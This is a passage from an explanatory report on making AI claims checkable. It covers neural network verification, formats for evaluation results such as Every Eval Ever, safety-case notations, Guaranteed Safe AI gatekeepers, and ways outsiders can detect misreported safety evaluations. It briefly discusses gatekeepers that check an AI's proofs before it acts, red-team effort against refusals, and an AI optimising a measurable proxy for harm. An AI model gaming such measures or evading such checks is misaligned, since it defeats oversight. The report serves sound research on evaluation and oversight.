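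Only a handful of neural network verifiers produce proofs, and most of those use their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connected the verifier Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and had the combined tool write proofs in Alethe, an existing SMT format, for an independent checker. The tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests. VNN-COMP's organisers describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal. Proofs matter more now that an AI-written verifier can come second in the competition, because few people will have read its code closely.

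### How far the method reaches

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier from the 2010s with 138 million parameters. A large language model can have a thousand times as many. The 18 properties for VGGNet16 concern small changes to a picture, affecting anything from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark were the closest in design to language models. To make verification feasible, their designers cut both transformers down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component. The resulting networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

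Memory is one obstacle, because the usual methods need the network and the data for its bounds to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on some networks without changing the bounds, and they completed a proof for a CIFAR-100 network this way. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to values that the verifier adjusts for each neuron, so splitting the weights is not enough.

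Most of the properties require that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Others apply to controllers, for example that a drone's controller stays stable from a given range of starting states. Some require outputs to move in the right direction, so that an aircraft part in better condition gets a longer predicted life.

SafeNLP comes closest to chatbot safety. It covers two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical queries where bad advice could do harm. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes. For each relevant sentence, the designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contains the lists for all of them. Each of the 1,080 properties requires the network to put every point in a box into the right class, and 662 of them fail. A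 proof covers only the points in the box, and a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't check how the language model turns sentences into numbers.

VNN-LIB could in principle express some claims about a large language model, such as that small changes to the numbers representing a given prompt never make "yes" the highest-scoring next word. To express the claim that a model "gives no dangerous help", someone would have to describe, as inequalities between numbers, every prompt that seeks such help and every answer that provides it. An answer may also be hundreds of words long, and the network has to run again for each word. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one file, so one could add a second network, trained to score how dangerous an answer is, and assert that the score stays low. A proof would then establish that the score stays low, but people would still have to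 judge whether the score accurately measures danger.

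## What formats exist for recording AI evaluation results?

Few claims about language models are exact enough to write in VNN-LIB. Developers mostly describe their models with test scores. One model can get very different scores on what people call the same test, depending on the set-up, so a useful record has to describe the set-up as well as the score.

### How the set-up changes a score

The harness, which builds the prompts, calls the model and scores the output, can by itself change a model's score by a large amount. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 63.7 per cent with one harness and 48.8 per cent with another. Researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, needed a long investigation to find the cause, according to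 IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, also needs a surrounding program called a scaffold. The scaffold can even decide which of two models looks better. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, two of Anthropic's models changed places:

| Model | In the scaffold Claude Code | In the scaffold CORE-Agent |
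|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

Sometimes results differ only because they were calculated differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is *e* raised to the power of the model's total prediction loss divided by the length of the text. That length can be counted in words or in tokens, the word fragments that models read. On one standard text, the same total loss gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The ratio of the logarithms of these figures implies about 1.28 tokens per word. Engineers use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If they compared the original model's per-token figure with the compressed model's per-word figure, they would see serious damage even if there was none.

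The question format can also hide a difference between models that matters for safety. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o1 and the newer o3 scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o1 scored 35 per cent on that version and o3 scored 44 per cent.

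### What the harnesses already record

Evaluation harnesses keep machine-readable logs. Three of the most widely used are Inspect (UK AI Security Institute), HELM (Stanford) and lm-eval-harness (the research group EleutherAI). Each has its own log format, so a program written to read one format can't read the others.

| Harness | What it writes | A difference that a converter has to handle |
|---|---|---|
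| Inspect | One file with the task, the settings, the steps, the scores and every question | The model's name may include the company that hosts it |
| HELM | A folder of separate files for the settings, the requests and the scores of each question | The file with the average scores may be missing |
| lm-eval-harness | A results file, with separate files for individual questions if the user asks for them | It notes whether *higher* scores are better, where another format may note whether *lower* ones are |

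A format that belongs to one company can also disappear when the company discontinues the product. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI has deprecated its Evals API, a service for defining and running tests. The company scheduled the shutdown for 30 November 2026 and told users to move to another tool, Promptfoo.

### One record in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a common format for results from any harness, leaderboard or paper. The EvalEval coalition, which Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host according to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, launched it in February 2026. It consists of a schema, a set of converters and a public collection of records. The schema has five blocks:

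- the source, meaning who produced the result and whether it comes from a test run or from a published document;
- the model, and the service or software that ran it;
- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are;
- the results, including what the metric means and how uncertain the score is;
- optionally, a second file with every prompt, answer and score.

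Here is a short record for the invented chemistry test from the start of this report, on which a model answered 812 of 1,000 questions correctly:

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "chem/lab-a/model-a/1796428800",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1796428800",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "University B",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
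  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "unknown"},
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model A",
    "id": "lab-a/model-a",
    "inference_platform": "lab-a"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "chem",
    "source_data": {"dataset_name": "chem", "source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": false, "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1
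    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.812},
    "generation_config": {"generation_args": {"temperature": 0}}
  }]
}
```

The long number is the time the record was created, 5 December 2026, in seconds since 1970. University B ran the test itself, using Inspect, on a Lab A model that it reached through Lab A's own service. The dataset is labelled "other" because it is private. The model scored 0.812 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

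The last line of settings and the name of the service are optional. The record could also include a standard error, which would be about 0.012 here. The harness is required, but contributors may enter "unknown" for both its name and version.

A validator checks each record before it enters the collection. It would reject this one if the model were missing or a top-level field name were misspelt. It would accept a score of 0.912 in place of 0.812, since both are numbers. It warns about likely duplicates but accepts them.

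### Where the schema is still unclear

Contributors interpret some of the schema's fields differently. In July 2026, EvalEval's *Review summary* listed 79 unresolved comments on the schema from its own community, many of them replies to one another. Several concern `evaluator_relationship`, which records the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer. The field can't show whether the evaluator also wrote the test. Contributors have also disagreed about whether it describes the website or the original tester when a website republishes others' scores.

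Another reviewer noticed that the schema has no field to distinguish an average over a group of tests from the score on one test. For example, Global MMLU Lite has a score for each language and an average over all languages, and the reviewer's software relies on guesswork to tell them apart. SMT-LIB could use mathematical definitions to settle similar questions about division and rounding, but EvalEval has to get contributors to agree on what "the evaluator" is.

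The rules for errors are simpler. Nobody may change or delete an accepted record. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record and links the two, and maintainers mark a faulty record as retracted. This should prevent the trouble that Schurr and colleagues had with SMT-LIB, where maintainers had removed duplicate files, leaving old competition results without a matching problem. Batzner and colleagues call these rules a proposal, because no one had yet disputed a record. If two sound test runs give different scores, as with LLaMA 65B, the collection keeps both and the maintainers don't rule on which is right.

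### What 230,000 results leave out

By May 2026 the collection had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, or test sets, many of which are variations on a few popular ones. Contributors had converted the results from 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, though they consider the low figure unrealistic. The estimate assumes short questions and leaves out agents, which are much more expensive to test.

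Most of the records contain little beyond the score. In 98 per cent of records, the service that ran the model is missing or "unknown". Contributors filled in the temperature in an average of 23 per cent of records across the 31 formats. That average weights every format equally, regardless of size, which makes the collection look better documented than it is.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts results instead of formats, using a cleaned-up version of the same data. The temperature was missing from 93.9 per cent of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5 per cent lacked at least one of the few settings that the paper treats as the minimum for a rerun. Both the developer and an outside tester had results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside testers' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average,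 and the developers' records contained none.

Some of these gaps probably arose during collection. A converter that copies only a table of scores will miss a temperature given in a footnote, so the original document may still contain the missing settings. But anyone comparing two scores still has to search for them, which a common format is supposed to make unnecessary.

Independent confirmation is also rare. Scores for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs came from only one party each. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold in 94 of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for, especially on small tests.

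### Fourteen tests, run again

To see whether the format helps people repeat results, Batzner and colleagues ran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks for which HELM's team had already published results. They converted their logs and HELM's to Every Eval Ever and compared them question by question. They matched the questions using a fingerprint computed from each prompt and its correct answer, which worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the scores agreed, and the exceptions had quite different causes.

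The three combinations that failed all involved Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two listings describe the same product. The old and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but they had no questions in common. HELM draws the questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. A newer version of pandas, a library for handling data, had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different questions. Anyone who matched the answers by ID number would have compared replies to unrelated questions.

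In the published records, Pythia scored zero on a reasoning test because all its answers were blank. The model had written answers, but they began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so HELM removed all the text before scoring. The new run used different software to serve the model and produced real answers, with low scores above zero. The common format exposed the blank answers, but Batzner and colleagues had to go back to HELM's own files to find out why they were blank.

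On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 per cent of the scores agreed for each model. The settings specified randomly sampled answers, so two runs should differ. If a model gets a question right with probability *p* in each run, two independent runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 4 per cent for every question, they agree 92.3 per cent of the time. This calculation simplifies the actual comparison, because the settings specified five attempts at each question and the published records contained only one.

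Every Eval Ever thus makes a record checkable only in the weakest of the three senses, because a program can confirm that the record is well-formed. The format helps people repeat a result and find out where a repeat went wrong, but it doesn't make the result repeatable. The record contains no certificate. It may include a checksum that shows whether the file of individual answers has changed since the checksum was computed, but someone who invented the answers could compute a checksum too. A valid record also doesn't rule out contamination, the presence of test questions in the model's training data.

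### Formats for other readers

Evaluation Cards is a website that combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It places every score in a hierarchy of up to five levels, which removes much of the confusion between averages and single tests. For example, the hierarchy shows that a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis.

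The site also warns readers about missing settings, thin documentation, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable, but it doesn't grade anyone. EvalEval's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* sets out the principle that an empty field stays visibly empty instead of being filled with an estimate. The test for missing settings is lenient. For ordinary benchmarks, it requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length, so a score can pass and still be impossible to repeat.

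The AI Safety Test Specification Schema, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a format for describing a safety test before anyone runs it. It covers the test's purpose, the hazards and languages included, the people who rate the answers, and the procedure for running the test. Despite its name, it is a fill-in-the-blanks template for people. It came out with an early version of MLCommons' safety benchmark, and its contributors included staff of Microsoft, Intel and Qualcomm.

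*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for describing tests of chemical and biological abilities in the reports that developers publish with new models. Some cover information that Every Eval Ever also records, such as the exact model version and the number of questions. Others cover how to get from a score to a conclusion. For example, a report should state in advance which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Every Eval Ever has no dedicated fields for these, although a regulator would probably care more about them than about the sampling temperature.

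People have to judge whether a report meets these criteria. Reed and colleagues applied them to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three authors discussed the differences and, in a few cases, voted. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. None of the reports gave full details of how the testers had prompted the model to do its best. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show what developers did without a standard. McCaslin and Righetti worked on both papers, so this was not an independent trial of the checklist.

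| Format | What it describes | Form | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness logs | One test run in detail | Machine-readable, different for each harness | UK AI Security Institute, Stanford, EleutherAI |
| Every Eval Ever | One test run and its scores | Machine-readable | EvalEval |
| Evaluation Cards | All the collected results for a model or benchmark | Website built on machine-readable records | EvalEval |
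| MLCommons schema | A safety test | Template for people | MLCommons |
| STREAM | A developer's report on its tests | Checklist for people | Researchers at GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford, among others |

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM concerns the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. The same is true of the other formats, so a pointless test would do well on all of them if every field were filled in.

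### Who submits results

There is little sign that frontier laboratories submit their results to Every Eval Ever. About 71 per cent of the collection comes from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and another 12 per cent from Hugging Face. Google DeepMind is the source of 108 results, or 0.05 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed as sources. Their models are among the most common in the collection, but mainly because other people tested them or copied their scores.

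AI laboratories publish their own results in reports and blog posts, with varying detail. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes OpenAI for publishing many results without the number of trials or a description of how it ran the test. The post treats these omissions as partly understandable, because the weeks before a release are chaotic and some planned trials may fail.

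Outside research, the developers of Drupal, a free program for running websites, chose Every Eval Ever as the common format for results from testing their AI features. According to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*, they first wanted to add a top-level field, but the schema forbids fields it doesn't define, so they put their data in `additional_details`, which accepts anything. Other programs can still read the records but can't interpret the extra data.

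Hugging Face may do more for adoption, because many people choose models there. It launched its own format, Community Evals, in the same month as Every Eval Ever. The only required fields for a score are the dataset, the task and the value. Each score appears on the model's page with a badge showing whether it was submitted by the model's author, submitted by someone else, or independently verified. EvalEval's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that posts scores there with a link to the full record. The converter covers four benchmarks so far and flags any score that conflicts with one already on the page. But the model's author owns the page and can hide results.

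### Many records or complete ones?

Every Eval Ever deliberately accepts incomplete records. If EvalEval had required even the minimal settings that Ghosh and colleagues look for, only 1,763 of their 50,461 combinations would have qualified, too few to show how poor the reporting is. Ghosh and colleagues add that evaluators have rarely adopted formats that require filling in long forms by hand.

As a result, most of the scores can't safely be compared. SMT-LIB, by contrast, accepts only files with a full header, and its files are far more useful for comparing solvers. That strictness works partly because an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem. Nobody has a complete list of the settings that determine a language model's score. Batzner and colleagues therefore decided against using any fixed set of settings to identify a test run. Their own rerun supports that decision, because the version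 of pandas mattered and few people would have thought to include a field for it.

Stricter rules for new runs would still help. The temperature behind a score in an old paper may be impossible to recover, but for a new run the converters can copy most settings from the harness's log, so requiring them would add almost no work for the contributor. The schema already labels these two cases `documentation` and `evaluation_run`, so it could require the settings only for the second. Some of EvalEval's reviewers want stricter rules too, such as a mandatory field for how the model was deployed.

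A requirement also works only if someone can reject incomplete records and submitters care about being rejected. SMT-COMP's organisers could insist on SMT-LIB because developers wanted to compete. If EvalEval rejected a laboratory's score, the laboratory could still publish it in a blog post, where most readers would have seen it anyway.

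## Can an AI safety claim itself be written in a form a machine can check?

Suppose a developer tests a model with 200 harmful requests and it complies with 18 of them. Formats such as Every Eval Ever can record that score. To conclude that the model is safe enough to release, someone still has to argue that the test requests resemble what real users will send, that the testers tried hard to bypass the model's refusals, and that the remaining failures are tolerable.

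In other industries, engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and high-rise builders now use them too. Regulators who rely on safety cases typically set a goal and leave the developer to show how the system meets it.

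### How GSN and SACM record an argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents an argument as a diagram. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six main elements:

| Element | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Goal | A claim |
| Strategy | An explanation of how lower claims support a higher one |
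| Solution | A reference to a piece of evidence |
| Context | The setting in which a claim applies, or a definition |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | The reason for a choice, such as a particular limit |

Two kinds of link connect the elements in the table. A "supported by" link leads from a claim down to other claims, a strategy or evidence, and an "in context of" link attaches the last three elements. A claim is not allowed to support itself, even through a chain of other claims. Authors can mark a claim as "undeveloped" if they have left its argument unfinished.

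The same structure can be written as text. Here is the developer's argument in the layout that *Syntax in YAML*, the documentation for one GSN tool, describes:

```
G1:
  text: Model A complies with under 10% of class H requests
  supportedBy: [S1]
  inContextOf: [C1, J1]
C1:
  text: Model A, version 3, with its standard filters
J1:
  text: Reasons for choosing 10% as the limit
S1:
  text: Estimate the rate from a sample of requests
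  supportedBy: [G2, G3, G4]
G2:
  text: The measured rate meets the limit
  supportedBy: [Sn1]
G3:
  text: The 200 test requests represent class H
  supportedBy: [Sn2]
G4:
  text: The testers tried hard enough to defeat the refusals
Sn1:
  text: Test log, 18 of 200 requests answered
Sn2:
  text: Report on how the requests were chosen
```

A program can detect that G4 has nothing beneath it and warn that evidence is missing. If someone listed G1 as support for G3, the program would find the loop. It could also flag an outdated link, such as one to a test log for version 2 of the model, if the log and the argument both record the version in an agreed field.

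The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a more elaborate standard for exchanging such files between tools. A metamodel specifies which kinds of object and link a file may contain, much as a schema does for a simpler record. *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), the official page of the standards body Object Management Group (OMG), lists a first version from January 2013, a current formal version, 2.3, from October 2023, and a 2.4 beta from September 2026. The standard has separate parts for arguments, evidence and terminology, and OMG lets a tool conform to one part without the others. A shared glossary helps authors use "class H" consistently, but no program can check whether they mean the same thing by it each time.

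*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) provides another machine-readable version of GSN in common formats for linked data. Bueno Momčilović released it in February 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

These checks establish only that an argument is well-formed. SCSC states that using GSN does not make an argument true, and leaves readers to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

### Is 18 out of 200 under 10 per cent?

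The measured rate is 9 per cent, which is under the limit. But it comes from a sample of 200 requests, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 per cent. The model passes if the rule tests the estimate, but fails if the rule tests the upper end of the interval.

The second rule is much stricter. For a model whose true rate is exactly 10 per cent, the standard error with 200 requests is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.12 percentage points. Under Wilson's standard method, the upper end of the interval is below 10 per cent only if the measured rate is at least 1.96 standard errors below 10 per cent. The measured rate can therefore be at most 5.8 per cent, or 11 requests out of 200. If a model kept complying with 9 per cent of requests, its developer would need to test about 3,500 requests to pass.

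The two rules lead to different kinds of mistakes. With 200 requests, a model whose true rate is 12 per cent would pass a test of the estimate about one time in six, while a model whose true rate is 8 per cent would fail a test of the upper bound about seven times in eight. A program can apply either rule exactly, but people have to decide which mistake is worse.

| Question | Who can settle it |
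|---|---|
| Does every claim have support, without loops? | A program |
| Does the log concern the model version named in the claim? | A program, if both files identify the version |
| Does 18 out of 200 pass? | A program, once the rule names the estimate or the upper bound |
| Did the model really comply 18 times? | A program can count the labels, but a person or another model has to assign them |
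| Are the 200 requests representative? | People |
| Did the testers try hard enough? | People |
| Is 10 per cent the right limit? | People |

The judgements also affect the arithmetic. The interval assumes that the requests are independent random draws from class H. If the testers wrote 40 requests and reworded each one four times, the 200 results contain less information than 200 independent ones would, and the true interval is probably wider. If the testers knew fewer tricks than real attackers do, the interval describes the wrong rate.

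### Valid arguments and true ones

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Programs check validity very well, so some researchers have proposed writing safety arguments in formal logic, as people do for solvers. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* shows that such a check can guarantee little. In an invented example, a program is given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is correct, but "bank" means a company in one premise and the side of a river in the other.

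The developer's argument could go wrong the same way. In G1, "class H requests" might mean all such requests that users will send, while in the test log it means only those on the testers' list. A proof checker treats both as the same symbol and accepts the conclusion.

Adding a premise doesn't solve the problem. Many safety cases argue that a system is safe because engineers looked for hazards properly and dealt with each one they found. That argument isn't strictly valid, because the engineers may have missed a hazard. It becomes valid if the author changes the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard", but as Graydon points out, this only moves the uncertainty into the premise. Likewise, assuming that the 200 requests are representative makes the developer's argument valid, but that assumption is what is in doubt.

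Whether formal logic is worth the trouble depends on which errors people make. An earlier review of three real safety arguments had found 45 fallacies. In 16, the reasons did not suit the claim; in ten, the language was ambiguous; and in five, key evidence was missing. Graydon judged that none of the seven kinds of error was strictly a matter of logical form, so a proof checker might have missed all of them. Three arguments are a small sample, but none of the 20 papers in Graydon's survey of proposals for formal arguments had substantial evidence that formalising helps. Managers and mechanical engineers may also be unable to read a formalised argument.

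The computer scientist John Rushby, who wrote some of those papers, argued that reviewers should let a machine check the logic so they can focus on questions that need expertise. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs, and in the study of real safety arguments, two reviewers each missed fallacies that the other caught. Rushby agreed that only experiments could show whether formalising safety arguments is worthwhile, and Graydon proposed several, such as measuring how many logical errors reviewers miss and how well non-specialists understand a formal version.

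The objection about effort largely doesn't apply to the simple checks on the YAML file, because the claims remain in ordinary English. Graydon knew of no evidence that authors often make structural errors that reviewers would miss. But AI developers change their models frequently, so an automatic warning that the evidence is about an older version is probably worth having.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

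Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI models grew quickly in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for both companies' own decisions and government regulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began researching them the same year, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches. But AISI acknowledges on its website that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for these models. It lists several open questions, including how to word the top claim, which notation to use and how to quantify confidence.

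Later work addresses parts of this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for deciding how much confidence a safety case deserves, to an existing template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and provides reusable templates. These categories could become fields in a file, but choosing the right category doesn't make the evidence stronger.

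Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think much of this work uses the name "safety case" without the methods behind it. The usual argument in an AI safety case is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Work on a safety case should therefore begin before development and continue until the system is retired. Critics call a safety case that merely confirms an earlier decision "paper safety".

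They also object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases depend on fitting each argument to its context. A machine-readable format carries this risk. A regulator could standardise how developers identify claims, evidence and versions while leaving the argument open, but developers may well copy whichever argument was accepted last time.

One of their examples shows how much a syntax check can miss. In a template about cyberattacks, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. GSN allows this, so a program that enforced GSN's rules would accept it.

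Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they handle dangerous abilities. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* notes that version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework connects levels of ability to safety cases and internal review, but that the public may still be unable to inspect the underlying tests and deliberations. A machine-readable argument is of limited use to outsiders if they can't open the evidence it cites.

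### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would replace much of the argument with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Clark Barrett, who helps write the SMT-LIB standard, is a co-author.

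Suppose an AI controls the drain of a tank that holds 100 litres. In the world model, at most 5 litres flow into the tank each minute and an open drain removes 8. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The AI proposes to check the level once a minute and open the drain whenever it reaches 95 litres. If the level is below 95 at a check, it can't reach 100 before the next one. If it is between 95 and 100, the AI opens the drain and the level falls by at least 3 litres over the next minute. So a tank that starts below 95 litres never overflows. A separate program, called a gatekeeper, can check this proof before it lets the AI operate the drain.

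The proof needs only an upper limit on the inflow, not the exact amount. Supporters call this kind of model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. But if a storm raises the inflow above that limit, to 9 litres a minute, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proven plan should succeed over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 per cent per minute, this lower bound is 90 per cent for 100 minutes but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The guarantee therefore need not be absolute, and it may be wise to verify an AI for a short period and then check again.

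The hard part is getting a trustworthy world model for anything more complicated than a tank. People can write one by hand for some aircraft controllers, but a model of an economy or a hospital would have to be partly learned from data. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews work on learned models that AI systems use for planning, and warns that even models with accurate predictions can be unsafe, because errors in memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI should build a simpler symbolic model alongside its learned one, so that a verifier can analyse the symbolic model.

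### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that it is hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on countless facts about the person who follows it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the model *believes* is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail once an AI optimises for it.

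They have several answers. For some systems, the overall safety requirement is easy to state even though the requirements for the parts are not. For example, a collision is much easier to define formally than what a pedestrian looks like. Developers can also use a stricter rule than necessary, or start with narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. AI could help by finding cases that a draft specification gets wrong. Finally, they argue that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs.

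Even the DNA example depends on human judgement. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explained that a biosafety board, not the machine, would decide which sequences are safe and list the permitted ones. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside that list.

Critics doubt that this goes far enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal by its co-author Nora Ammann. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings when asked whether the proposal is feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology.

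In the post, Ammann narrows the claim considerably, recommending the approach for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains but conceding that it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not give the developer a way to write the claim about harmful requests in a form a machine can check.

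### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The main test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Its first plan included training specialised AI systems to build models and proofs. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of these skills anyway.

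In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from that work to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

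Software is a sensible place to start because a program's behaviour can be defined exactly. An earlier American programme, HACMS, built verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. This took much expert labour, which AI may now greatly reduce. AI has already proved the Unique Games Conjecture, so finding proofs is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

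As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on these, and wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and surprising consequences. The plan also discusses developers sending proofs to a regulator. The regulator can check a proof without trusting the developer, but needs some other reason to believe that it applies to the system in use.

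## Can an outsider check that an AI evaluation was run as reported?

Suppose the developer who reported 18 harmful answers out of 200 had counted 30. The file would still be well-formed, and the safety argument built on it would still pass every structural check. Outsiders have several ways to catch a false record.

| Method | What an outsider can establish | Whom the outsider must still trust | What can stay secret | Cost |
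|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published logs | The score matches the logged answers | The developer | The weights | Almost nothing |
| Hashes published in advance | Nobody has swapped the model or the test | The developer, for the result | The weights, and the test until its release | Almost nothing |
| Rerun by a third party | An independent score | The evaluator, and often the developer | The weights or the test, but rarely both | Another test run and skilled staff |
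| Signed record | Who vouches for the result | The signer | Everything outside the record | Almost nothing |
| Trusted hardware | A known program gave this result on these files | The chip maker, and usually the cloud provider | The weights and the test | Little extra computing on recent chips, but much legal and code review |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights with a known hash gave these answers | Nobody, if the cryptography and the checking program are sound | The weights | Dozens of times the original computation |

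### Logs, hashes and reruns

If the developer publishes every request, answer and label, anyone can recount the harmful answers and dispute the labels. Readers may also find problems that are not visible in the total. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of facial recognition that works much better on white and male faces than its overall accuracy suggests. But a developer can invent answers as easily as it can invent a total. Publishing the test also lets other developers train on it, and answers about weapons may be dangerous to publish.

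A hash, the kind of fingerprint that Weber used to recognise scrambled problems, can show that a file has not changed. Before the evaluation, the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and the evaluator publishes a hash of the test. The hashes don't reveal the files, although the evaluator should add random text to a short test so that nobody can find the questions by guessing. Changing one digit in either file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. When the evaluator later releases the test, anyone can confirm that it is the original, but the hashes don't show that anyone ran it.

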